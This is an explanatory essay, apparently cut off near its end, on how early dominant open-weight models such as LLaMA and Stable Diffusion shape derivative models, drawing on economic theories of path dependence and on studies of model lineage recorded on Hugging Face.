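# Path dependence in open model ecosystems: how a dominant first release shapes the models built on it

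## Open models, fine-tuning and path dependence

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so people who want a model for their own purposes usually start from an existing open-weight one, and at any given time many of them choose the same one. That model's license, behavior and internal layout can then carry over into thousands of other models and the software written to run them. Economic historians call it path dependence when early choices like this keep shaping what comes later. Most of the evidence for path dependence in AI comes from two releases, the image generator Stable Diffusion (2022) and the language model LLaMA (2023).

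Open language models fit poorly with the expectation that early winners stay on top. The early leader, LLaMA, came from Meta, an American company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. This raises the questions of what later models took from the early defaults and how much of it outlasted those defaults.

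### Weights, and what "open" covers

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. (Parameters are the weights plus a few other learned numbers.) Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. Everything the trained model can do depends on those numbers. The smallest LLaMA has about 6.7 billion of them and the largest about 65 billion. The main training run for the largest took roughly 21 days on 2,048 data-center processors, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that run for free. The saving is larger at today's frontier, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

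People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Under the definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open source software, publishing the weights is not enough. A developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models fall short because Meta publishes no training code and its license restricts what users may do. Llama is typical in falling short. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the data description the definition requires. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness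 in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example of a fully open model.

Developers building on an open model can remove bad training data and retrain the model if they have the data, the code and enough computing power. If they have only the weights, they can only train the model further and hope that this removes any flaw the original data left.

Releasing weights is also irreversible, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but other copies survive on private disks and other servers. The developer also cannot correct the model for everyone, as the operator of a closed model can. People can therefore keep building new models on an early version long after its developer has replaced it.

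### Making one model from another

When tracing how models descend from one another, a base model is a model that someone uses to make another. The new model is a derivative, and the default base is the one most builders in an ecosystem choose at a given time. Researchers also use "base model" to mean a language model that has finished its general training but has not been trained in conversation. A chat model is still a base in the first sense if people build on it. There are four common ways to make a derivative.

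Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. The builder supplies examples of the desired behavior, such as medical notes or text in a language the model handles badly, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it produces a new file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) identified this as a problem for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, because every new task needed another 350-gigabyte copy. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and is short compared with the original training, so much of what the base model learned normally survives.

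To make an adapter with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Hu and colleagues introduced, the builder freezes all the base model's weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that correct its calculations as it runs. For GPT-3, the extra file was 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth the size of the full model. A hundred adapted versions sharing one base would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. But an adapter works only with the particular weights it was trained to correct, so everyone who downloads it also needs a matching base model.

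Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, with no new data and often no training. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with seven billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one of the few values that four bits can express reduces that to about 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead. The rounding loses some accuracy, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. Of the four methods, quantization is the closest to copying, since it aims to produce a model that behaves like its parent on a cheaper machine. The result is still a separate file, often made by someone other than the original developer.

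A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one. The simplest method averages corresponding weights, so the models must share a layout. In practice they should usually share an ancestor as well, because two networks trained separately tend to store the same ability in different places, and averaging their weights degrades that ability. Because a merge has several parents, the lineage of merged models is more like a web than a family tree. Merging also gives builders a reason to stay close to a popular base, where there are more models to merge with.

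Builders chain these steps freely. A model on somebody's laptop may be a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, with an adapter added.

### Path dependence and lock-in

The standard reference for path dependence is David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a paper about typewriters. David called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on its outcome. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, writes more plainly that outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes and not only on present conditions.

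David's example was the keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent in 1867 on a machine whose typebars kept jamming, and he spent years rearranging the letters so that the typebars would clash less often. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873, and its mechanics largely finished the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s there were still probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were soon selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam and a keyboard David considers more sensible.

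Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Typists had a reason to learn the layout that offices owned, which in turn gave offices a reason to buy it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars gave in and offered QWERTY as an option, because it was easier for them to rearrange the keys than for trained typists to relearn them.

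David traced the outcome to three conditions. The parts of the system, here the keyboard and the typist's memory, had to match, which he called technical interrelatedness. The system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. And the investment in skill was hard to reverse. These conditions have fairly direct counterparts among open models. An adapter fits only its own base model, guides and software accumulate around the popular choice, and a builder who changes base has to repeat earlier work. The switching cost is whatever a builder loses or must redo in moving to another base model. It is probably lower for models than for typists, because a builder who has kept the training examples can run the same fine-tuning on a new base, whereas a typist has to retrain by hand.

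Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which users would lose more by leaving an early choice than they would gain from a better alternative. Path dependence in general requires only that early events changed which later outcomes were likely. Suppose every builder abandoned a default base model, but its successors all kept its file format so that the old tools would still work. Nobody would be locked in to the old model, but its early adoption would still have influenced the format of later ones.

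Economists dispute the QWERTY example because *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout, which would mean that the market never got stuck with a bad keyboard. This objection challenges the claim that the result was inefficient. It is less damaging to David's account of how QWERTY won because, as Puffert observes, Liebowitz and Margolis did not address the part about independent typing instruction. Similarly, the persistence of a default AI model does not show that builders had a better alternative.

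### The two founding releases

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with support from Stability AI's team and two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Researchers got access first. The public release followed on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

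Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial research license to applicants approved case by case. On 3 March, a link to the files appeared on the web forum 4chan, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. From then on, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, despite its license.

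"First" in this history means the first model that was good enough. Outsiders could already get OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM before LLaMA, but Touvron and colleagues judged none of them competitive with strong closed models such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, as LLaMA was. Even LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. Meta's researchers had deliberately trained small models on far more text than was usually recommended, accepting more expensive training to get a model that was cheap to use. Stable Diffusion had a similar advantage. Willison compared it to OpenAI's DALL-E, with the crucial difference that its makers had "released the whole thing".

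Both models could also run on machines that individuals might own, though this was truer of the image model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which plenty of gaming cards had. LLaMA needed more. Meta ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a single processor, but it was a data-center part. One early downloader, quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, needed about 22 gigabytes to load even the smallest version, an amount only the largest gaming cards had. Storing that version at four bits per weight makes it small enough for an ordinary laptop, so LLaMA became a hobbyist's model partly through its own derivatives.

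### Three kinds of inheritance

A derivative can take over legal terms, behavior and technical design from its base, and these do not travel together.

License terms carry over to derivative models only if people pass them on. Stability AI told users in its release post that the license "must accompany any distribution of the model" and must reach the end users of any service built on it. But a derivative works just as well when somebody uploads it with a different license, or with none. Whether the terms survive depends on what each uploader knows and bothers to do, and on whether anyone objects. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that such terms are often hard to enforce.

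A fine-tuned model can inherit behavior through the weights of the model it starts from, and its builder may not know about it. For example, a program selected the images in LAION's training collection for Stable Diffusion by rating their beauty, based on scores from the model's early testers. Those testers' taste influenced the weights that everyone who fine-tuned the model started from. Later training can also weaken what the first developer put in. Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Some of what looks like a model's behavior comes from separate software instead of the weights. Stable Diffusion's software package included a separate classifier to screen out unwanted pictures, so anyone who took only the weights had a model without it.

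A model's technical design persists because whatever is built to work with the model has to fit it. The smallest LLaMA passes lists of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer and the next size up passes 5,120, so an adapter for one will not fit the other, even though the same developer released both on the same day. A design can also spread without anyone reusing the weights. LLaMA's developers took its method of tracking word order from GPT-Neo and another component from PaLM, but trained the model from scratch. A design can therefore stay in use after every descendant of the model that made it popular is gone, while behavior stored in the weights cannot persist in the same way.

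A fine-tuned model may carry the wrong license and refuse fewer requests than its parent, yet still run in every tool written for that parent. Licenses, refusals and tools therefore need separate evidence. Counting the models that keep their parent's license reveals little about how many of its refusals they keep, and neither count measures how much the tools attract developers to the parent.

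## Why an early default attracts more builders

A popular base model can attract builders because others have already chosen it, whatever its merits. The standard account of this process comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) examined what happens when two rival technologies each become more useful as more people adopt them. According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Arthur concluded that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions. Economists had generally reasoned that markets choose the best technology without that qualification.

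### Arthur's model

People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person takes whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. For open models, A and B are two base models and the people are builders, each of whom adds one derivative that later builders can use.

The payoff has two parts: a fixed amount that reflects the newcomer's taste, and a further amount for every earlier adopter. Take a builder who prefers B. Call the fixed amounts *a* for A and *b* for B, with *b* the larger, and call the benefit from each earlier adopter *s*. If *m* builders have chosen A so far and *n* have chosen B, then A pays *a* + *s* × *m* and B pays *b* + *s* × *n*. The builder goes against taste and chooses A when

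*a* + *s* × *m* > *b* + *s* × *n*,

which rearranges to

*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*) / *s*.

Even people who prefer B choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by the benefit each earlier adopter adds. From then on, every newcomer chooses A and its lead can only grow. If B's lead passes a matching threshold instead, every newcomer chooses B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders who prefer B value it 10 points above A, and that each existing derivative of a model adds half a point to its value for the next builder. The threshold is 10 / 0.5 = 20, so once A leads by more than 20 derivatives, every new builder chooses A. Puffert's version has a taste advantage of 2 points and adds a tenth of a point per adopter, which gives the same threshold because only the ratio matters.

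Until one side's lead crosses its threshold, everyone chooses by taste, and the lead goes up or down by one with each choice, like a running count of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk between two thresholds, where crossing either one settles the outcome. If both thresholds are 20 and the two sides start level, each has an even chance of winning. If A gets ten ahead, its chance rises to about three in four, even though everyone who chose A did so only by taste.

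However, tipping can take so long that a better base model could easily be released first. With these numbers, an average of about 400 builders arrive before one side wins. The wait grows with the square of the threshold, so if each derivative were worth a tenth of a point, the threshold would be 100 and the average wait about 10,000 builders.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the argument, explains why the winner is unpredictable. An observer may know everyone's tastes and payoffs but not the order in which people will arrive. When adoption benefits later adopters, a chance early lead can decide the outcome. Without that benefit, the order hardly matters, because the fluctuations average out and the market ends up split evenly.

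By the same arithmetic, a newcomer needs a larger advantage against an established default. Suppose A has 200 derivatives, each worth half a point, and B has none. B must then be better by more than 100 points to win a builder over. If 80% of what people built for A also works with B, B starts with the equivalent of 160 derivatives. The remaining gap of 40 derivatives is worth 20 points, so B needs an advantage of just over 20 points.

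This carry-over makes A easier to replace, but B's developer can benefit from the 160 derivatives only by making B compatible with the tools and formats built around A.

The two-hundredth derivative probably helps the next builder less than the first did, although the formula assumes they help equally. Arthur showed in 1983 that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of adoption run out. In the illustration, if derivatives stopped adding anything after the fiftieth, A's stock would never be worth more than 25 points, however many people built on it. Once B also had fifty derivatives, builders would again choose by taste. The size of a default's lead is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it attracts builders, unless the later derivatives still add something useful.

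### What earlier builders leave behind

For base models, Arthur's benefit per adopter is what earlier builders made or learned, which helps the next builder in different ways.

Tutorials and published training recipes let builders copy settings that already work for the base, which saves them trial and error. A large collection of ready-made adapters is a reason to choose a base even for people who never train anything, because they can just download one. More people use the tools for running and fine-tuning a popular base, so more of the tools' faults have been found. Researchers testing a new fine-tuning method will also want to use the base from earlier published comparisons, because with a different base they couldn't tell whether the method or the model had made the difference.

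Builders also learn a model's quirks, such as which instructions it misreads and what kind of training data makes it worse. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changed models' scores and their ranking. Prompts tuned for one model may therefore work badly on another. The paper also cites work in which adapters trained on one version of a base model got worse after its developer updated it.

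Adapting a model often costs more in labor than in computing. Xu and colleagues describe a project that fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to choose headlines. A two-hour training run cost about $3 in processor time, but the researchers rated the effort of implementing the system as high. Repeating that run on a new base is easy, but checking the result and fitting it into a product take longer. Familiarity with the old base helps most with those two tasks.

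A count of derivatives can overstate how much they help other builders. Outsiders learn nothing from a company's private fine-tune, and a tenth quantized copy of the same model adds little to the first nine. The count can also understate the benefit, since one good training tool may help more people than a thousand uploads.

Growth records are consistent with a self-reinforcing process, but they do not prove one. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) took an equation devised for citations of scientific papers and fitted it to the cumulative number of fine-tuned models made from each base. Its three adjustable quantities are how soon a base attracts fine-tuning, how long the interest lasts, and the base's "relative fitness" compared with others. The equation fitted most bases well, though some had abrupt jumps. But a good model would attract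 many derivatives even if builders ignored what others were using, and that appeal is hard to separate from the pull of earlier derivatives using cumulative totals alone. The equation also allows interest in a base to fade with age, which Arthur left out.

### Know-how that does not carry over

Some of what builders accumulate while working with a default model makes it easier to switch to another. Xu and colleagues built an economic model of the resulting conflict, with three participants: a developer with an AI model already on the market, a company that adapts that model for its own product, and a rival developer that releases a model later.

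By using the first model, the company learns how to adapt it, which lowers the cost of continuing with it. The part of this know-how that doesn't transfer to another model creates what Xu and colleagues call learning-based lock-in. In their analysis, resources the first developer has made public, such as architecture details, configurations and training tools, weaken this lock-in by making the rival's product cheaper to adapt as well. When the two developers' terms are otherwise equal, the company stays only if its private experience saves it at least as much as the public resources would save it if it switched.

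Suppose, again with invented figures, that adapting either model from scratch to a given quality would cost 100. If experience makes the company 1.4 times as efficient with the old model, staying costs about 71. If public resources make it 1.55 times as efficient with the new one, switching costs about 65, so the company switches. If the first developer had published less, switching might have cost 80, and the company would have stayed.

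Openness therefore draws builders to a default, which gives them experience that favors staying, but it also makes leaving easier. Which effect matters more to the developer depends on how strongly experience accumulates. In one pattern that Xu and colleagues derive, a developer whose customers learn little that is specific to its model publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. With somewhat stronger learning, the developer profits more by withholding some material. With stronger learning still, it cuts its fee and opens up again, though not completely, because the extra use now builds enough experience to keep customers.

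An extension of the model lets some of the company's experience carry over to the rival, which makes the company's lead harder to keep.

Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable, so their result concerns how developers choose between close alternatives. It does not show that experience would keep anyone using a clearly worse model, and they use "lock-in" even for cost advantages far too small to do that. The pricing results apply to developers who charge for running their models, as Alibaba does for its open-weight Qwen models on its own cloud. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home pays no such fee, though the comparison between experience and reusable resources still applies. The size of either saving in practice is still unknown. To measure them, Xu and colleagues propose giving comparable teams different amounts of practice with one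 model, then recording the time and cost of new tasks on both models.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

In Arthur's basic model, nobody makes a mistake that a better-run market would have avoided, because people have different tastes. Another of his examples is more troubling. Option A gives the first adopter 10 points, and the payoff rises by 1 for every ten adopters. Option B starts at 4 points but rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so no one adopts B. Yet B would have been the better choice for everyone once more than about thirty people had adopted it. Over a hundred adopters, B would have given 1,750 points in total, compared with 1,450 for A.

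In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that this trap depends on people knowing oddly little. If adopters all gain as their technology spreads and can foresee how far it will spread, they will choose B from the start. If, as Arthur intended, only later adopters get the higher payoffs, anyone who knows the pattern would rather wait, so somebody has to give the first adopters a reason to move. An owner of B could subsidize them and recover the money from the larger gains later, but Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owns or prices the technologies. And if nobody knows that B would turn out better, it is hard to call the choice of A a market failure.

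Liebowitz and Margolis went on to separate three claims that people make under the name of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects and leaving it would cost something, but it was as good as any other. Builders might settle on one of two equally good base models because it came out a month sooner.
- **Second-degree:** the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it. Builders might standardize on a design and find two years later that another would have been cheaper to run.
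- **Third-degree:** the outcome is worse than an alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have reached, or could reach now. Every builder might know that a newer base would repay the cost of moving, while each waits for the others to go first.

Of the three degrees of path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish, only the third is an avoidable error, and they argued that no one had convincingly documented a case. Their standard is demanding because it includes the cost of getting everyone to agree to a change. If that cost exceeds the gain from changing, staying put is efficient by their definition. Puffert accepts this standard as a guide for governments deciding whether to intervene, but finds it much less useful for explaining why things turned out as they did. Builders of new technology can seldom foresee what it will become, and an early choice may shape an industry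 for decades without anyone having made an avoidable error.

Of their examples, Liebowitz and Margolis examined the contest between two home video formats most closely. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time, twice what Betamax then offered, and was outselling it within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Betamax's head start as the default had failed to protect it against a rival with one feature that buyers wanted. But the same feedback that protects a leader can also speed its fall once a rival pulls ahead. Puffert cites evidence that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

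Experiments point the same way. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes economists who had people choose repeatedly between competing platforms in a laboratory. In sixty rounds of competition, the participants never got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a large head start. But they had not spent months fitting a product to one platform, so the result is better evidence about whether groups can coordinate than about whether individuals can manage the work of switching.

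Puffert's strongest case on the other side is the small coal wagon that British railways kept using until the mid-twentieth century. One historian estimated that larger, modern wagons controlled by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the wagons had many owners, and a railway would have saved little until a large share of them had changed. The problem lasted until the state took over both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

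A builder who moves to a better base model gets most of the benefit immediately, whatever everyone else does, because chatbots built on different models don't have to be compatible with each other. The main exceptions are people who depend on sharing adapters or merging models. Developers releasing a new base also have reasons to help builders move. They can pay for tools and documentation in advance, and may recover the expense by selling hosting, even though the weights are free. Technology companies have known this strategy for decades. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, formerly of Sun Microsystems, on the company's programming language: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

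### A test for open models

One practical test of the strength of path dependence is whether builders stay with a default after a better and equally available rival appears. If most leave soon afterward, the models already built on the default mattered less to them than the rival's advantage. The default language model has changed repeatedly since 2023, so there are several cases to examine.

Builders may keep choosing a default over its rivals for reasons unrelated to its early start. A rival that scores higher on benchmarks may still be worse at a particular builder's task. A rival is also less available if its license forbids commercial use or it needs a machine that few people own.

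If a default does survive a fair comparison, it matters whether the people choosing it are established builders or newcomers. Builders with a finished product would have to redo prompts, adapters and tests to switch, so they may reasonably keep an old base until they retire the product. Newcomers have no such work to redo, so if they too choose the older base over a better one, the attraction must lie in what other people have built around it, which is the effect Arthur described. Evidence about newly started projects is therefore more useful than a running total of derivatives, in which an abandoned default can stay on top for years.

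## How descent between models is recorded and counted

Counting the models built on a default base requires a record of their origins, because a file of weights may not show where they came from. For open models, the main record is on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and it consists mostly of what uploaders choose to write down.

### The base_model tag

Every model on Hugging Face has its own repository, which holds the model's files, usually a written description (the model card), and metadata such as the license, languages and task. The `base_model` metadata field is for the name of the model the uploader started from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the format of the resulting tag as `base_model:ORG/MODEL`, where ORG is the account that published the parent. Longer tags, such as those beginning `base_model:finetune:`, also give the type of relationship.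 Hugging Face uses these tags to link each model to its parent, and the links, or edges, make up the model tree.

A fine-tuning or adapter edge is evidence that someone has developed the parent further. A quantization edge shows only that people want to run the parent. A merged model has an edge from each of its parents. None of these edges records how much the child differs from the parent.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gives the example of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model whose family tree had 147 members. IBM's base model had 18 children, of which five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The other 128 models in the tree descended from those two, so most of the tree descended from IBM's model through somebody else's version of it.

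### The shape of the trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1.86 million public models then on Hugging Face, and the text of every model card. About two-thirds of the models had a card. The site has since passed three million public models, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026).

The comparison of relatives uses only the fine-tuning edges, because adapters and quantized copies seldom have derivatives of their own. Merges are also left out, since they have several parents and it is hard to say what generation they belong to. This leaves 191,072 parent-child pairs.

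Most of these trees are broad and shallow. Only 40,922 of the fine-tunes, about a fifth, had a parent that was itself a recorded fine-tune. The line went back a step further for only 10,965. The data also contained about 120 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. The average fine-tune had roughly 1,250 siblings, though a few enormous families account for most of the pairs. Across all types of derivative, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

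When Laufer and colleagues restored the other types of edge, following only the first parent listed for each merge, they found models nearly 40 generations below their root. But most recorded fine-tunes are one step below their root, so only one recorded round of later training could have altered what the base model's developer put in.

### Metadata as DNA

Laufer and colleagues adapted their method from evolutionary biology. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA and asked whether related models had more of it in common than unrelated ones.

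Their main measure starts from a list of the most frequent terms in all the metadata, where a term is a word or a pair of neighboring words. Each model gets one number for each term *k*:

weight of *k* = (times *k* appears in the model's metadata) × (number of all models / number of models whose metadata contain *k*)

The second factor gives rare terms more weight, since two models that share an unusual tag have more in common than two that are both labeled as English. If *u* and *v* are the resulting lists of numbers for two models, then

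similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the denominator, |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *u*'s entries, and |*v*| is defined likewise. The result is 0 for models with no terms in common and 1 for models with the same terms in the same proportions.

Suppose two models have two terms each, every term appears once, and they share one. If the shared term occurs in a quarter of all models' metadata, its weight is 4. If each model's other term occurs in a third, its weight is 3. The lists are then (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), and the similarity is 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64. If the shared term were the more common one, with a weight of 3, and the other terms had a weight of 4, the similarity would be 9 / 25 = 0.36.

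Models in the same family were considerably more alike than pairs drawn at random, and similarity fell as the number of generations between two relatives grew. Both results are what inheritance would predict. However, siblings were more like each other, on average, than either was like their parent. Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the comparison with two simpler measures, one of which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and when they applied all three measures to the model cards.

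### Why siblings are closer than parent and child

If models copied their parent's metadata with occasional random errors, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of errors would separate siblings and only one would separate a child from its parent. A small calculation shows that for siblings to be more alike, changes must be both frequent and in the same direction.

Suppose each child changes a particular trait with probability *p*. Parent and child then agree with probability 1 − *p*. If the changes scatter over many possible values, two siblings agree more or less only when neither has changed, which has probability (1 − *p*)². That is always smaller than 1 − *p*. But if every change leads to the same new value, siblings also agree when both have changed, and the probability becomes

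(1 − *p*)² + *p*².

If all the children that change a trait change it in the same way, siblings agree with each other more often than with their parent only when more than half of the children change it. When 60% change it, for example, siblings agree 52% of the time, and parent and child agree 40% of the time. If the children had instead changed the trait in many different ways, siblings would have agreed only about 16% of the time.

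Laufer and colleagues found that traits change in consistent directions. Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives tend to list one or a few, most often English. Derivatives' model cards are about half as long as their parents', and about 30% contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Task labels changed on 23% of the edges, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. License labels also drifted in a consistent direction.

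A rate of 23% is well below one half, so the sibling result probably comes more from other parts of the metadata. Fine-tuning software is a likely source because it writes the same tags and template text for every user. Siblings also share a tag that names their parent, which the parent lacks. If Laufer and colleagues left that tag in the text they compared, it would have made siblings look more alike for a trivial reason. A base with 500 fine-tunes supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings, so the average mostly describes the largest families.

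The comparison is between descriptions of models. A fine-tune can have a new license label, a shorter card and a different list of languages while its weights hardly differ from its parent's. The fast, directed change in these descriptions is good evidence about how uploaders label and document their work, but metadata cannot show whether the models' behavior changes as quickly.

### What the tags leave out

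If an uploader leaves the `base_model` field blank, the model looks like a root, even if its ancestry is obvious to people who know it. A completed field doesn't prove descent either, since an uploader can name the wrong parent by mistake or to benefit from a better-known model's reputation.

Even accurate tags can divide a family misleadingly. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, each with its own page and no listed parent. Laufer and colleagues therefore treated the 0.5-billion-parameter and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated. That is reasonable for tracing weights if neither version started from the other's weights. But the two share a developer and a model generation, so anyone studying how a design or a license spreads would want them in one family.

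Intermediaries cause a similar problem. Unsloth, a community account, republishes popular models in quantized and ready-to-tune versions, and someone who fine-tunes one of these may name it as the parent. If an analysis counts only fine-tuning edges, the quantized copy then becomes the root, and the link to the original developer is lost.

Changes to Hugging Face can also look like changes in the models it hosts. The site began recording model creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every earlier model that date. Laufer and colleagues point out that this could make old models appear more alike than they are. New fields and automatically written model cards have a similar effect, because they change what uploaders report even if people build models the same way as before.

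### Inferring descent from the files themselves

Researchers have tried to fill these gaps using evidence that uploaders do not have to supply. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, 2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for license and for method of derivation were empty. Their tool, SemFin, predicts the missing entries from a model's tags and configuration file. Most working models have this file because the standard loading software needs it to build the network before reading in the weights.

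SemFin uses only the names of the settings in the file, not their values. The names are informative because derivatives change them in regular ways. They often drop general text-generation settings, such as `temperature`, and add settings for a particular task or for quantization. Classifiers trained on these patterns identified a model's architecture type correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

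Ajibode and colleagues then used SemFin to fill in missing labels for 167,089 models. The number of chains they could trace by method of derivation rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning turned out to be heavily underreported. SemFin predicts how a model was made from a parent already on record, so it can't find missing parents. Longer chains are also more likely to contain a wrong prediction. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being right, all three labels in a chain would be right 73% of the time.

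The weights contain more direct evidence, but most ways of comparing two sets of weights are symmetric, so they can show that two models are close but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a third member of the family as a "witness".

To find out which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues treat each model as a point whose coordinates are its weights. If a parent is at (0, 0), two of its fine-tunes might be at (1, 0) and (0, 1), since different training data tend to push a model in unrelated directions. Measured from the parent, the angle between the two children is 90 degrees, which has a cosine of 0. Measured from the first child, the angle between the parent and the other child is only 45 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.71, because both directions involve undoing the first child's training. Li and colleagues calculate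 this cosine from both candidates and choose the one with the lower value as the parent. Among real language models, the cosine averaged about 0.02 when measured from parents and 0.55 when measured from children.

In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness, and a variant found the root of all 16 families. The method was less reliable at telling parent-child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Image generators were harder, and the better variant got 90% of the directions right and found four of five roots.

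Li and colleagues' method works only on models already known to be related. To establish that relationship first, they tried an existing test that compares models' outputs. It recognized 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. Their method can place a merge of two related models below their common root, but it cannot identify which models were merged. They took the correct answers from Hugging Face's metadata and descriptions, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with the declared record, not how often that record is wrong.

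Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, dealt with disputes, in which someone claims that one particular model descends from another. Write θ_P for the parent's weights, θ_C for the suspected child's and θ₀ for the weights from which the parent's own training began. They construct a third network with weights

θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C,

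which is meant to represent what fine-tuning changed. If the descent is real, what the child kept of the parent's knowledge and what this network contains should together match what the parent knows. To check this, Shang and colleagues give all three networks the same test inputs, convert the responses into lists of numbers, and train a small additional network to score the match.

For fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, the test detected 97% of true relationships and reported 2% of false ones as true. The figures were 99% and 1% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and about 100% and 2% for Stable Diffusion 2. In one family of image classifiers, scores fell steadily from parents to grandparents to great-grandparents, so they gave a rough measure of how far apart two related models were.

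Distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate another's outputs, is harder to detect because it copies no weights. In an experiment with image classifiers, detection fell from 99% to 76% for the most accurate imitation and 36% for the least accurate. Deleting many weights also weakened the test, though deleting half of them badly damaged the models.

A false-positive rate of 2% may be tolerable for one disputed pair of models when there is other evidence to consider. But at that rate, checking 1.86 million unrelated models against one popular base would produce about 37,000 false matches. These methods are therefore better suited to checking particular claims of descent than to replacing the tags for counting families.

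### Why counts of one family differ

Published totals for Qwen vary by about a factor of two, depending on how models are counted. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, and more than 200,000 models when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

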